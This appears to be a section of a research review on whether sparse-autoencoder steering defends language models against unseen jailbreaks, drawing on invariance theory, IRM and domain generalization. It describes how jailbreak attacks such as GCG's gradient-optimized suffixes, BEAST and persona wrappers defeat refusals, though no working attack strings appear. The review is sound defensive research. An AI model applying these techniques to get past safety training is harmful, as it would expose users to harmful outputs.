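The test used 100 jailbreak prompts from three public collections. The fitting data contained no jailbreaks, so all of these attacks were unseen. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 5 on eleven aspects of safety. With Morise's best method, harmlessness averaged 4.86 and fluency 4.99, so garbled text can't account for the safety score. The improvement was small, though, since the lowest harmlessness score among the six conditions, which included the model without steering, was already 4.47.

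Both named baselines used the same SAE. One keeps the features with the largest differences in mean activation, and the other, from Zhao and colleagues, divides the difference by the features' variance. Each used ten features, and their vectors had the same length as the one from Morise's best method, which had the highest overall safety scores. So the choice of features can matter even when their number and the steering strength are fixed. But without a dense baseline, we can't tell from this experiment whether using an SAE helps.

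The invariance explanation does not easily account for this result. Morise's fitting data had no wrappers, so selection had no wrapper-specific signals to drop, yet the vector still helped against jailbreaks. Four of the ten features fire on harmful content or on the wording of compliance and refusal, such as "I cannot provide a". The other six fire on phrases that manage a conversation, such as "Thank you for sharing". Perhaps the vector mainly pushes the model towards the style of a polite refusal. That could work against many kinds of attack, as the shared-mechanism explanation would predict.

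An earlier paper, *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared sparse with dense steering, but not on jailbreaks. Its sparse method uses pairs of prompts with and without a desired attribute, and selects the features that are active on the last token of some prompts in one group but none in the other. When Gemma 2 2B runs, the method raises the features from the group with the attribute and sets those from the other group to zero. The change made by zeroing depends on each feature's current value, so unlike CC-Delta, this method doesn't reduce to adding a fixed vector.

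On 200 plain harmful requests, the unsteered model refused 94%. Dense steering in the style of Panickssery and colleagues raised this to 99%, and sparse steering raised it to 100%, a difference of two requests. The prompts were new but contained no attacks, so the result doesn't show whether either kind of steering transfers to unseen jailbreaks.

The measurements of text quality by He and colleagues are more informative. Averaged over tests of safety, fairness and truthfulness, the number of grammar errors per hundred tokens rose from 0.78 without steering to 1.18 with dense steering, but only to 0.95 with sparse steering. He and colleagues searched for the best steering strength, so some of this gap could reflect differences in strength. But if sparse steering does less damage, one can steer more strongly before the model loses too much ability. Sparse steering would then look better on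 every attack, seen or unseen, in a comparison like that of Assogba and colleagues. Better transfer would have to appear as an additional gain on unseen attacks.

Ordinary SAE features may not be the best ones for steering, either. The usual training objective has no term for relationships between features. At ICML 2026, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues argued in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* that this is a poor fit for refusal, which seems to depend on patterns spread across many neurons. They build a graph linking neurons that tend to be active together, then train the SAE so that each decoder column varies smoothly over the graph, which roughly means that the training discourages a column from giving very different weights to linked neurons. Their system also uses a two-gate controller to regulate the steering as the model runs.

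On Llama 3 8B, Yeon and colleagues compared this SAE with an ordinary one in an otherwise identical system. The graph added 20.1 points to a measure of selective refusal on JailbreakBench and 16.8 on HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. Such a large gain from a constraint unrelated to particular attacks fits the regularization explanation, although the graph also contains information about how the model works. They report that their system beats other activation-steering methods and remains effective against several jailbreak attacks. The gates may account for part of that lead, so it isn't clear how much comes from the sparse features.

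### Passing activations through an SAE

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) took a ready-made SAE and, on every token, replaced the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction of it. They didn't choose features or compute a steering vector, so the intervention only deletes the reconstruction error, which CC-Delta keeps.

The main attacks also differ from role-play and persuasion. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and refines it over hundreds of steps, using the model's gradients to find tokens that make a harmful answer more likely. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish. BEAST builds such a string without gradients, by searching through likely continuations. Saiyed and colleagues ran both attacks on six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and let the attacker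 optimize against each model with the SAE in place. The SAE lowered the median success rate from 55% to 19% for GCG and from 19% to 10% for BEAST.

Nobody had fitted the SAEs to any attack, so every attack was unseen, and nobody tried to separate causal features from spurious ones. An SAE can therefore make a model more robust without the causal feature selection that the invariance explanation relies on. The fact that a defence containing an SAE generalizes is, by itself, weak evidence for that explanation.

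The effect varied between models. On Llama 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 50% to 14%, but BEAST's rose from 12% to 17%. With the SAE in place, the model also complied with 26% of plain harmful requests, up from 19%, so the SAE seems to have interfered with its safety training.

Saiyed and colleagues tested whether sparsity mattered by trying GCG strings written for the undefended Gemma 2 9B on the same model with SAEs of different sparsity. The strings succeeded 77.3% of the time without an SAE.

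| Average active features per token | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

Fewer attacks got through when the SAE was sparser. A test on Llama 8B showed a trend in the same direction, with 0.5% of attacks getting through at 32 or 64 active features and 2.3% at 128 or 256, but the difference is only about four prompts out of 218.

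Saiyed and colleagues attribute the results to a bottleneck. This kind of attack has to find token changes that move the activations in a useful way. If the activations must pass through a sparse reconstruction, only movements that a few features can express reach the later layers, so the attacker has fewer directions to work with.

The gradients give this explanation some support. On Llama 8B, the average cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps rose from 0.50 to 0.80 with the SAE, and the attack ended 31% further from its goal, as measured by its loss. Saiyed and colleagues take the more similar gradients as a sign that the search had stalled. The gradients also spread over slightly fewer directions. On Gemma 9B, the gradients again became more similar and the attack again ended further from its goal, but the number of directions hardly changed. So there is good evidence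 that the SAE makes the attacker's search harder, but less that it does so by removing directions.

They also argue that successful strings share a common set of features. The strongest features of two attack strings overlap by 0.36 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.09 for an attack string and a random text. But two random texts overlap by 0.33, almost as much as two attack strings, so the overlap among attack strings is only weak evidence for a special set of attack features.

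A simpler possibility is that the SAE damages the model. Sparser SAEs usually reconstruct activations less accurately, so the trend in the table could come from any loss of information. A damaged model may fail to give an answer that a judge would count as harmful. Saiyed and colleagues didn't run a general ability test such as MMLU or compare the SAE with random errors of the same size, so we can't separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of ordinary damage.

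The bottleneck can't explain CC-Delta's results, because adding a fixed vector doesn't remove any directions, and an attacker can still move the activation anywhere they could before. This may also be why Assogba and colleagues found no consistent trend across their 13 SAEs. In CC-Delta, the SAE's sparsity affects only which columns are available for building the vector, whereas in the experiment of Saiyed and colleagues it affects how much of every activation gets through. The two findings therefore don't contradict each other.

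Passing activations through an SAE helped much less on ready-made jailbreak prompts, which are closer to the attacks in the CC-Delta experiment. With the SAE, the average success rate fell from 23% to 16% according to one automatic judge and from 45% to 41% according to another, while a simple check for refusal phrases showed no real difference. The bottleneck explanation predicts this smaller effect, since nobody had optimized these prompts against the model's activations.

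### The unreliability of dense steering vectors

If sparse steering transfers better, part of the reason may be that dense steering is unreliable. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested the kind of steering vector that Panickssery and colleagues introduced, on many behaviours posed as multiple-choice questions. The effect varied a lot between questions, and on some it was the opposite of what was intended. For some behaviours, part of this variation depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was option A or B.

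It is easy to see how such a detail could get into a vector. Suppose that the desired answer is A in 70% of the fitting examples and B in the rest, and the undesired answer always has the other letter. If a and b are the letters' average contributions to the activation, the difference of the means contains

(0.7a + 0.3b) − (0.3a + 0.7b) = 0.4(a − b)

and the vector pushes the model towards answering A as well as towards the desired behaviour. With equal numbers of A and B this term disappears, so an experimenter who knows about the problem can largely prevent it. With jailbreaks, that is harder, because the plain requests contain nothing to balance the personas in the wrappers.

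Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict when a steering vector will work. They computed the difference in activations within each pair of examples and found that steering was more effective when these differences pointed in similar directions. When the differences point in dissimilar directions, their mean can be a poor guide to any single case.

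CC-Delta's scoring rule also gives higher scores to features that are consistent across examples, so it may do better than a dense mean by discarding the parts of the vector that vary between them. Those parts could again be either wrapper-specific signals or noise. The rule would not filter out a spurious signal that all the fitting examples share.

Dense vectors do sometimes work on new data. Tan and colleagues found that they often transferred well to changed prompts, though they failed for several behaviours. Dense vectors fitted to one class of jailbreak have also worked against other classes.

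*Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) addresses the same concern, that steering fitted to a fixed set of jailbreaks fails on new ones, with a dense method that uses no jailbreak prompts. The method takes activations from harmful requests that the model refuses and moves them along directions found without labelled examples, to simulate what the activations might look like if a jailbreak had succeeded. It then trains a function that computes a separate shift for each activation, so that simulated jailbreaks return to the region where the model refuses and activations from harmless prompts stay where they are. The two steps repeat, with the simulated jailbreaks chosen to be hard for the current defence.

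Attack success was mostly below 5% across three models and six families of real jailbreaks. All six families were unseen, because training used only simulated attacks. As training went on, the simulated activations covered more of the space that real jailbreaks occupy.

CC-Delta is designed to intervene on only a few reliable features, whereas this method trains against as many kinds of disturbance as it can generate. This method's success shows that a defence using raw activations can transfer. The dense baseline's weak transfer in the CC-Delta experiment may therefore be due less to raw activations than to the use of a single mean difference fitted to five similar wrappers.

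## What invariance theory predicts about sparse selection

The invariance explanation uses an idea from statistics. If one thing causes another, the relation between them should hold when conditions change, while a mere correlation may not. Statisticians find out which relations hold by comparing data collected under different conditions. Choosing a small number of features doesn't require this comparison, so it can pick features whose relations fail when conditions change.

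An environment is a set of conditions under which someone collects data. For jailbreaks, it is usually one type of attack. A signal is invariant if it has the same relation to the outcome in every environment. A shortcut is a signal that predicts the outcome in the training environments but fails in others.

### A sparse predictor that picks the shortcut

Suppose we want to predict Y, and may use only one of two variables, X1 or X2. The data come from this system, in which every variable averages zero and N and M are independent noise:

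X1 has variance 1

Y = X1 + N, where N has variance 1

X2 = Y + M, where M has variance 0.25 in the first environment and 1 in the second

X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The example is adapted from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). The best slope for predicting Y from a variable X is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), which leaves an average squared error of Var(Y) − Cov(X, Y)²/Var(X). The results below use equal amounts of data from the two environments.

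| | Slope, first environment | Slope, second environment | Slope, pooled data | Error, pooled data | Error of the pooled predictor if Var(M) = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 14.6 |

Anyone who pools the data and keeps the single best predictor will choose X2, because its error is less than half that of X1. In a new environment where M has variance 25, this predictor's error rises to about 14.6, while always guessing zero would give an error of 2. The error of the predictor built on X1 stays the same.

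So a sparse rule selected the shortcut, and more data from the same two environments would have led to the same choice. Comparing the environments reveals the problem, since the slope on X2 is 0.89 in one and 0.67 in the other. Allowing both variables doesn't help, because the best coefficient on X2 still changes, from 0.8 in the first environment to 0.5 in the second.

However, the pooled predictor based on X2 beats X1 when the variance of M is below about 1.5. A shortcut can therefore do better in environments like those in the training data and much worse in unfamiliar ones.

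### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method, called invariant causal prediction (ICP). It assumes that some set of variables, S*, satisfies the same equation in every environment:

Y = μ + γ·X_S* + ε

The constant μ, the coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise ε must stay the same across environments, and the noise must be independent of the variables in S*. Everything else may change. The direct causes of Y meet these conditions if the changes between environments don't act on Y itself.

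ICP tests every possible subset of the variables, including the empty one. In the faster of two versions that Peters and colleagues describe, ICP fits a single regression to all the data using only the subset's variables, then checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. If they differ, ICP rejects the subset. ICP returns only the variables that belong to every subset it accepted.

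If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that every variable ICP returns belongs to S*. ICP tests S* along with the other subsets and returns only the variables shared by every subset it accepts, so if it accepts S*, all the returned variables must be in S*. Wrongly accepting another subset doesn't weaken this guarantee, because it can only remove variables from the result.

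The guarantee doesn't cover how many causes ICP finds, which may be none. In the example above, ICP rejects {X2} and {X1, X2} and accepts {X1}. But it also accepts the empty set, because Y has variance 2 in both environments and so looks the same without any predictor. The two accepted sets share no variables, so ICP returns nothing. If the variance of X1 also rose to 4 in the second environment, the variance of Y would rise to 5, the test would reject the empty set, and ICP would return X1. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) says that ICP easily collapses to the empty set when the environments don't differ enough.

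In data from gene-knockout experiments, Peters and colleagues found a gene whose activity varied more when other genes had been knocked out. After they accounted for the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant. The second gene is thus a plausible cause, but ICP would return it only if it appeared in every accepted subset, not just this one.

Invariance in the observed environments doesn't prove causation. If M had variance 0.25 in both environments, X2 would pass every test, although it would still be an effect of Y and would fail once the variance of M changed. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, notes that economists have known since the 1940s that causal relations are invariant. Inferring causation from invariance usually requires a great many environments or extra assumptions.

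The same work gives a reason to prefer a causal predictor. Among linear predictors, the causal one has the smallest worst-case error across all environments that leave the mechanism producing Y unchanged, however much they change the other variables. This is useful for a defence against jailbreaks because the attacker chooses the environment. The drawback is that a causal predictor ignores signals that would often have helped.

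ICP itself would be hard to apply to SAE features because it requires that an attack influence the outcome only through the measured variables, which is doubtful for jailbreaks. If the variables are the features on the request's tokens at one layer, the wrapper's own tokens can still influence the reply, because later layers attend to them directly. The relation between the features and the reply would then differ from attack to attack, and perhaps no subset of the features would be invariant.

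The other problem is computation. With 65,000 features there are 2^65,000 subsets, so one would first have to shorten the list of features, usually by running an ordinary regression on pooled data. Gu and colleagues prove that even with two environments and linear relations, deciding whether any non-trivial invariant subset exists is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

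### Invariant risk minimization and its failures

ICP needs variables that are already meaningful, and neither image pixels nor the coordinates of a dense activation are. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which also learns the variables. IRM looks for a transformation of the input, called a representation Φ, for which the same classifier w on top of Φ is optimal in every training environment. Among the pairs (Φ, w) that satisfy this condition, it chooses the one with the lowest total error.

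Checking the condition exactly is hard, so in practice they minimize

Σ over environments e of [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

where Rₑ is the average error in environment e. Here Φ produces the prediction directly and w is a single number that rescales it. The slope is zero when no rescaling would reduce the error in that environment. The setting λ determines how much this matters compared with accuracy.

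The condition works well in the two-variable example. Take any prediction of the form P = v₁X1 + v₂X2. Rescaling P can't help if the average of (Y − P)P is zero, which works out as

a + b = a² + b² + b² Var(M), where a = v₁ + v₂ and b = v₂

This equation has to hold for both Var(M) = 0.25 and Var(M) = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 0.75b² = 0, so b is 0 and X2 gets no weight. Then a = a², so a is 0 or 1, and a = 1 has the lower error. IRM finds the causal predictor here, whereas ICP returned nothing. But if M had the same variance in both environments, the two equations would be identical, and IRM would choose the ordinary regression, which puts weight on X2.

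Two environments were enough because there was only one shortcut. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a classification problem with many shortcuts. In its model, each environment has its own average values for the environment-dependent features, and the input is a linear mixture of these and the invariant features. The paper proves that IRM recovers the right predictor if there are more environments than environment-dependent features. With fewer, some predictor that relies on those features usually meets IRM's condition and has a lower error than the right one.

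Suppose, for example, that two cues predict the label and carry independent noise of the same size. Their strengths are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. Each cue is unstable, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both environments, so it looks invariant. If the strengths were −2 and −1 in a third environment, a classifier based on the sum would be wrong most of the time there.

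CC-Delta's fitting data contain five wrappers. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, five environments can rule out at most four independent kinds of environment-dependent signal. Long templates written by different people surely differ in more ways than that, including length, tone, persona, layout and the kind of answer requested. Real problems may need fewer environments than the theorem requires. Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments often sufficed in their experiments, although they had no general theory of when this happens.

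The results are worse when the input is a non-linear mixture. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the ideal one on all but a tiny fraction of the training inputs and almost satisfies IRM's condition. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, this predictor behaves like an ordinary one that uses every correlation. It fails in the situation IRM was meant for, and the failure would be almost impossible to detect from the training data.

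Other failures depend on how similar the environments are. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) argues that when training environments are very similar, a predictor that relies on shortcuts can keep the IRM penalty small. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds that a relaxed form of IRM can fail even when two environments contain enough information to determine the invariant predictors. For these reasons, experimenters sometimes vary the environments deliberately. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), for example, applies IRM to text classification using training sets that differ in the strength of their shortcuts.

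*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) measures this variation with γ, which is roughly the largest gap between environments in the expected value of a shortcut feature. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are invariant. In one well-behaved case, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/γ², so halving the gap quadruples the data needed. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. This is a problem for a set of five jailbreak wrappers in which four are similar because they rely on a persona or a special mode.

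A large γ isn't sufficient, either. Zhou and colleagues point out that some shortcuts may vary a lot while others hardly vary at all. For example, the wrapper that asks for a Wikipedia article looks very different from the others, but all five place text before the request, so comparing them couldn't show that a feature responds only to the presence of such text.

### The best case for sparsity

Gu and colleagues use the example of telling cows from camels to distinguish two ways that a feature that shouldn't be in a predictor can harm it. The animal's body shape is the invariant signal. The time of the photograph is irrelevant to the answer, so including it only adds random error, which shrinks as data accumulate. Background colour helps in the training data because cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a predictor that uses it remains biased however much data there is.

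Sparse selection removes features like the time of the photograph under the regularization explanation, and features like the background under the invariance explanation. Standard sparse regression methods can remove the first kind quickly and reliably under mild conditions, but they have no special ability to remove the second. Gu and colleagues conclude that searching for invariance is fundamentally harder than searching for sparsity.

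*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) gives the strongest theoretical argument for combining sparsity with SAE features. It defines a representation as disentangled if each feature corresponds to one underlying factor, regardless of the features' order and scale. In an entangled representation, the features are mixtures of factors.

Suppose two independent factors, f₁ and f₂, each have variance 1, and the outcome equals f₁. A disentangled representation provides f₁ and f₂ separately, while an entangled one might provide g₁ = f₁ + f₂ and g₂ = f₁ − f₂. A predictor that can use both features has zero error with either representation, since f₁ = (g₁ + g₂)/2. If it can use only one feature, the disentangled representation still gives zero error, but the best prediction from g₁ has an error of 0.5.

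Lachapelle and colleagues prove the general version. Without a sparsity limit, a predictor fitted by maximum likelihood gives identical predictions from disentangled and entangled representations, because it can undo the mixing. A limit reduces estimation noise for both, but a predictor using the entangled representation may then be unable to express the right answer. In a simulation, sparse regression on disentangled features did clearly better than the alternatives when only 5% of the factors mattered and there were very few samples. As the number of samples grew, all the methods came to perform about equally.

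CC-Delta seems to meet some of these conditions. Its data are scarce, since it uses 2,020 pairs to choose among at least 65,000 features, and it steers with well under 5% of those features. If the SAE's features are disentangled enough, sparse selection should beat a dense average.

However, the theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. The benefit it describes is less estimation noise, which is the regularization explanation. It gives no reason for a sparse predictor to avoid shortcuts. In the example with X1 and X2, the signals are already separate variables and there is no estimation noise, yet the sparse rule still picks X2. Disentanglement makes it possible to leave out a shortcut without also losing something useful, but someone still has to know which feature is the shortcut.

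It is also doubtful that SAE features are disentangled in the required sense. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tested SAEs on data with known underlying concepts in superposition. The tests used a compositional shift, meaning they combined concepts that never occurred together in training. For example, training might include concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. An unseen jailbreak is arguably similar, because it combines a familiar kind of harmful request with concepts that did not accompany it in training.

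The SAEs failed to recover the underlying concepts under this shift, and either the encoder or the decoder could have been responsible. An SAE's encoder estimates which concepts are present in one quick step learned from the training data, and its decoder columns are supposed to be the directions of those concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that solves for the best sparse combination separately for each activation. This didn't close the gap when the algorithm used the SAE's decoder columns, but it recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it used the true directions. The main problem was therefore that the decoder columns pointed in substantially wrong directions.

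The perfect score with the true directions matters to the general argument for sparsity. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a model with a million possible concepts, of which 100 are present at once. They estimate from theory that a good non-linear method could recover those concepts from about 920 dimensions, while a linear one would need about 20,000. A typical activation has around 4,000 dimensions, so sparse methods could in principle extract concepts that a linear reading of the raw activations can't, but the SAEs in these tests fell well short of that.

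Only part of this failure is relevant to CC-Delta. It applies a fixed vector without using the encoder at run time, so encoder errors on unseen attacks can't affect it. But if the decoder columns point in the wrong directions, each selected feature includes parts of other concepts, and leaving a feature out doesn't fully remove the concept in its label. The evidence comes mainly from artificial data, since nobody knows the true concepts inside a real language model.

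### How CC-Delta's rule treats attack-specific features

We can calculate from CC-Delta's published rule how it would treat features with different patterns across attacks, though Assogba and colleagues don't do so. The calculation requires only the size of their fitting data (404 requests in each of five wrappers) and the simplifying assumption that a feature either shifts by a fixed amount in a pair or doesn't shift at all.

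| Where the feature shifts | Share of all pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In every pair under one wrapper | 20% | Passes the Wilcoxon test, score 0 |
| In every pair under two wrappers | 40% | Passes the Wilcoxon test, score 0 |
| In every pair under three wrappers | 60% | Score 2.04 |
| In every pair under four wrappers | 80% | Score 2.5 |
| In every pair under all five wrappers | 100% | Deleted by the 95% filter |
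| In 60% of the pairs under each wrapper | 60% | Score 2.04 |
| In 90% of the pairs under each wrapper, up under three and down under two | 90% | Score 1.07 |

A feature that shifts under only one wrapper easily passes the significance test, because its 404 non-zero differences all have the same sign. But its median difference is zero, so CC-Delta would use it only after running out of features with a non-zero median. The same is true of a feature that shifts under two wrappers. The rule therefore removes the peculiarities of individual templates, which partly supports the invariance explanation.

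An ablation by Assogba and colleagues is consistent with the invariance explanation. They kept the comparison of shared tokens but replaced the statistical steps with a ranking by mean difference, which substantially worsened the trade-off between safety and ability on Llama. Ranking by the mean can select features that shift under only one wrapper, which the statistical steps would exclude. If a feature shifts by 9 under one wrapper, its mean over all the pairs is 1.8, so it ranks above a feature that shifts by 2 in 60% of the pairs under every wrapper. However, the statistical steps also remove features whose differences are erratic, so the result is just as compatible with the regularization explanation.

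The rule does not compare attacks. A feature that shifts in every pair under three of the five wrappers and never under the other two scores 2.04, the same as a feature that shifts in 60% of the pairs under each wrapper. Pooling the data hides the fact that the first feature's shifts depend entirely on the attack and the second's do not depend on it at all. A feature tied to personas and special modes, which four of the five wrappers use, could score 2.5 and rank above both. Even a feature that moves in opposite directions under different wrappers can be selected, although with a lower score.

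In ICP's terms, pooling the wrappers merges five environments into one. Peters and colleagues show that merging environments never enlarges the set of causes one can identify, and that this set is empty when there is only one environment. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly object to the common practice of shuffling together data from different sources, because it destroys information about what is stable. CC-Delta's rule is closer to a majority vote among the pairs than to a test of invariance.

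The 95% filter is harder to judge. CC-Delta deletes any feature that shifts in every pair under every wrapper, even though such a feature seems to be the most invariant one possible. If all jailbreaks worked by completely suppressing one feature, the filter would delete that feature. But a feature that responds only to the presence of text before the request would also shift every time, and the filter is meant to remove such format effects.

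The filter doesn't seem to remove such position effects reliably, either. Lin and colleagues found 21 first-token features in their replication, and these should shift in nearly every pair. But if the replication applied the filter as published, each of them must have shown no difference in at least 5% of the pairs. Token matching may be responsible. If a wrapper changes how the model splits the first word of the request, the matching step can drop that token from the comparison, which leaves the feature at zero on both sides. If this always happened under one wrapper, the share of pairs in which the feature shifts would fall to 80%, and the feature would get a score of 2.5. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

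A more basic difference is that ICP and IRM look for a stable relation between the features and an outcome, while CC-Delta has no such outcome because it selects features from prompts alone, without using the model's responses. It finds features that change when a wrapper is present. Some of those changes may make the model comply, while others may be side effects of the wrapper that don't affect the reply. The rule also gives the same weight to pairs in which the jailbreak failed as to pairs in which it succeeded. There must have been many failures, since Llama resisted many of the attacks without any defence.

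So invariance theory gives no reason to expect CC-Delta's selected features to be attack-invariant causes. If they are, it will be because of how the SAE represents jailbreaks or because of luck with the five wrappers, since the selection rule does not ensure it.

### Stable effects without invariant features

CC-Delta could still work on unseen attacks. Invariance theory mostly concerns predicting an outcome from observations, whereas steering changes the system. An intervention can have the same effect in every environment even if none of the features it changes is an invariant predictor.

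The two-variable example shows the difference. Suppose someone can add a constant c directly to Y, so that Y = X1 + N + c. Y then rises by c in all three environments, including the one where M has variance 25. Before the intervention, c was zero everywhere, so no analysis of the data could have identified it as a useful predictor. Conversely, X2 is the best single predictor in the training data, but setting X2 by hand does not change Y, because X2 is only an effect of Y.

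Something similar could happen inside a language model. Suppose that a later layer computes a refusal signal and that the model refuses when the signal exceeds 3 (the numbers here are invented). Different attacks lower the signal in different ways. Suppose also that adding a fixed vector at an earlier layer happens to raise the signal by 2.5.

| Prompt | Signal before | Signal after | Response with steering |
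|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play attack | 1 | 3.5 | Refuses |
| Persuasion attack | 2 | 4.5 | Refuses |
| Payload splitting | 0 | 2.5 | Complies |
| Ordinary harmless question | −1 | 1.5 | Answers |
| Harmless question that sounds dangerous | 1 | 3.5 | Refuses by mistake |

The vector might consist entirely of features that stop activating under role-play wrappers and are unaffected by persuasion. Those features would be useless for predicting whether a persuasion attack will succeed. Steering with them would still stop the attack, provided that their decoder columns point partly in a direction that raises the refusal signal. The intervention acts downstream of the attack, so it doesn't matter how the signal became low.

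For this to work, the rest of the model has to be stable. Peters and colleagues describe a related principle, known as autonomy or modularity, in which an intervention that replaces one equation in a causal system leaves the others unchanged. Steering literally meets this condition, because the weights of the later layers don't change. But those layers are not linear, so the same intervention can have different effects depending on the rest of the activation. In earlier tests of dense steering, a vector's effect varied a lot from one question to the next.

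This account could explain some of the results better than the invariance explanation. In the replication, the first-token features improved safety even though they respond to the position of the request. On Llama, the dense difference computed on the request's tokens did not improve safety, but a selection of its SAE features did. If the features that CC-Delta leaves out reduce the refusal signal, removing them would help against every attack, whether or not they are related to particular wrappers.

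One result on Gemma 9B doesn't fit, however. Dense steering did better than CC-Delta on attacks like those in the fitting data but worse on unseen ones, so the effect of at least one of the two vectors must depend on the attack. X2 in the example shows the same pattern relative to X1, doing better in familiar conditions and worse in unfamiliar ones. We would expect this if the dense vector contained signals specific to the five wrappers.

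## Shortcut learning and domain generalization experiments

If wrapper-specific signals made dense steering transfer poorly on Gemma 9B, they acted as shortcuts. Researchers have studied shortcuts in image and text classifiers, where they can control which signals are misleading. Several have tested whether making a network sparser removes the shortcuts. These experiments study prediction, so they apply to steering only by analogy.

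### Why classifiers learn shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes shortcuts in many kinds of machine learning. An image classifier may seem to recognise cows well but fail on a cow at the beach because it relied on the grass. The language model BERT beat chance at finding the correct line of an argument by detecting words such as "not". When researchers removed such cues from the dataset, its performance dropped to chance.

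Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all predicted the answer, so the training data did not favour shape, the intended rule. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

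The rule a network learns depends largely on how easy it is to learn. Once a network has found a simple predictor, the usual training objective does little to make it learn others, and the usual optimization methods also favour simple functions. In extreme cases, the network's decision depends on a single pixel. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) cites evidence that when several spurious signals are equally informative, models tend to use the simplest.

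Sparse selection can favor a template cue over harmfulness, because the cue may occupy a single feature while harmfulness is spread over many. As an invented example, let Y be how harmful a prompt is, and let each of 36 features equal Y plus independent noise with variance 9. One more feature responds to a template, and in the training data it equals Y plus noise with variance 1. The best linear predictor weights each feature in inverse proportion to its noise variance, and a predictor limited to a few features will choose the template cue first.

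| Features allowed | Share of the weight on the cue | Average prediction if the cue reverses (correct value: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −1 |
| 5 | 69% | −0.38 |
| 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 37 | 20% | 0.6 |

The last column rescales the weights to add up to 1. The fewer features the predictor can use, the more it depends on the cue. When the cue reverses, the predictor still gets the direction right with all 37 features but gets it wrong with five. Sparsity therefore has the opposite effect to the one the invariance explanation requires.

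The example doesn't apply directly to CC-Delta, which doesn't choose features by how well they predict harm. But its score favours features that shift by a uniform amount, and features that respond to simple cues are likely to do that. In the replication by Lin and colleagues, 21 of the 25 selected features responded to the position of the request, a very simple cue.

### Leaving one domain out

Domain generalization is the problem of training a model on several kinds of data, called domains or environments, so that it works on a kind it has never seen. The standard test leaves one domain out. The PACS dataset, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes of object. Researchers train on three domains, test on the fourth, and repeat until each has been the test domain once. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be to fit a defence to four types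 of attack and test it on a fifth.

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of specialised methods for domain generalization, usually testing them with different networks and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and compared nine methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks in all. One of the nine was ordinary training, which pools the domains and minimizes the average error.

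| | All seven datasets, tuned on training domains | Coloured digits, tuned on training domains | Coloured digits, tuned on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, had the highest average accuracy, but it beat ordinary training by only 0.2 percentage points. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings.

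The coloured digits are the only dataset built around a known shortcut, since the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. IRM did much better on them than ordinary training, but only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings using results from the test domain. They could not find those settings from the training domains alone, so they argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

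Tuning on the test domain raised the average for ordinary training from 67.0 to 68.9, even with only 20 tries per method. If Assogba and colleagues tuned on the unseen attacks, CC-Delta may have gained in the same way, and by more than dense steering, which has only one setting to tune.

Later methods have done somewhat better. On four of the datasets, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 59.8% for ordinary training, 52.2% for IRM and 61.9% for the newer method SAGM, all with the same network. But ordinary training also reached 61.9% with a different pretrained network, so changing the network helped as much as switching to SAGM.

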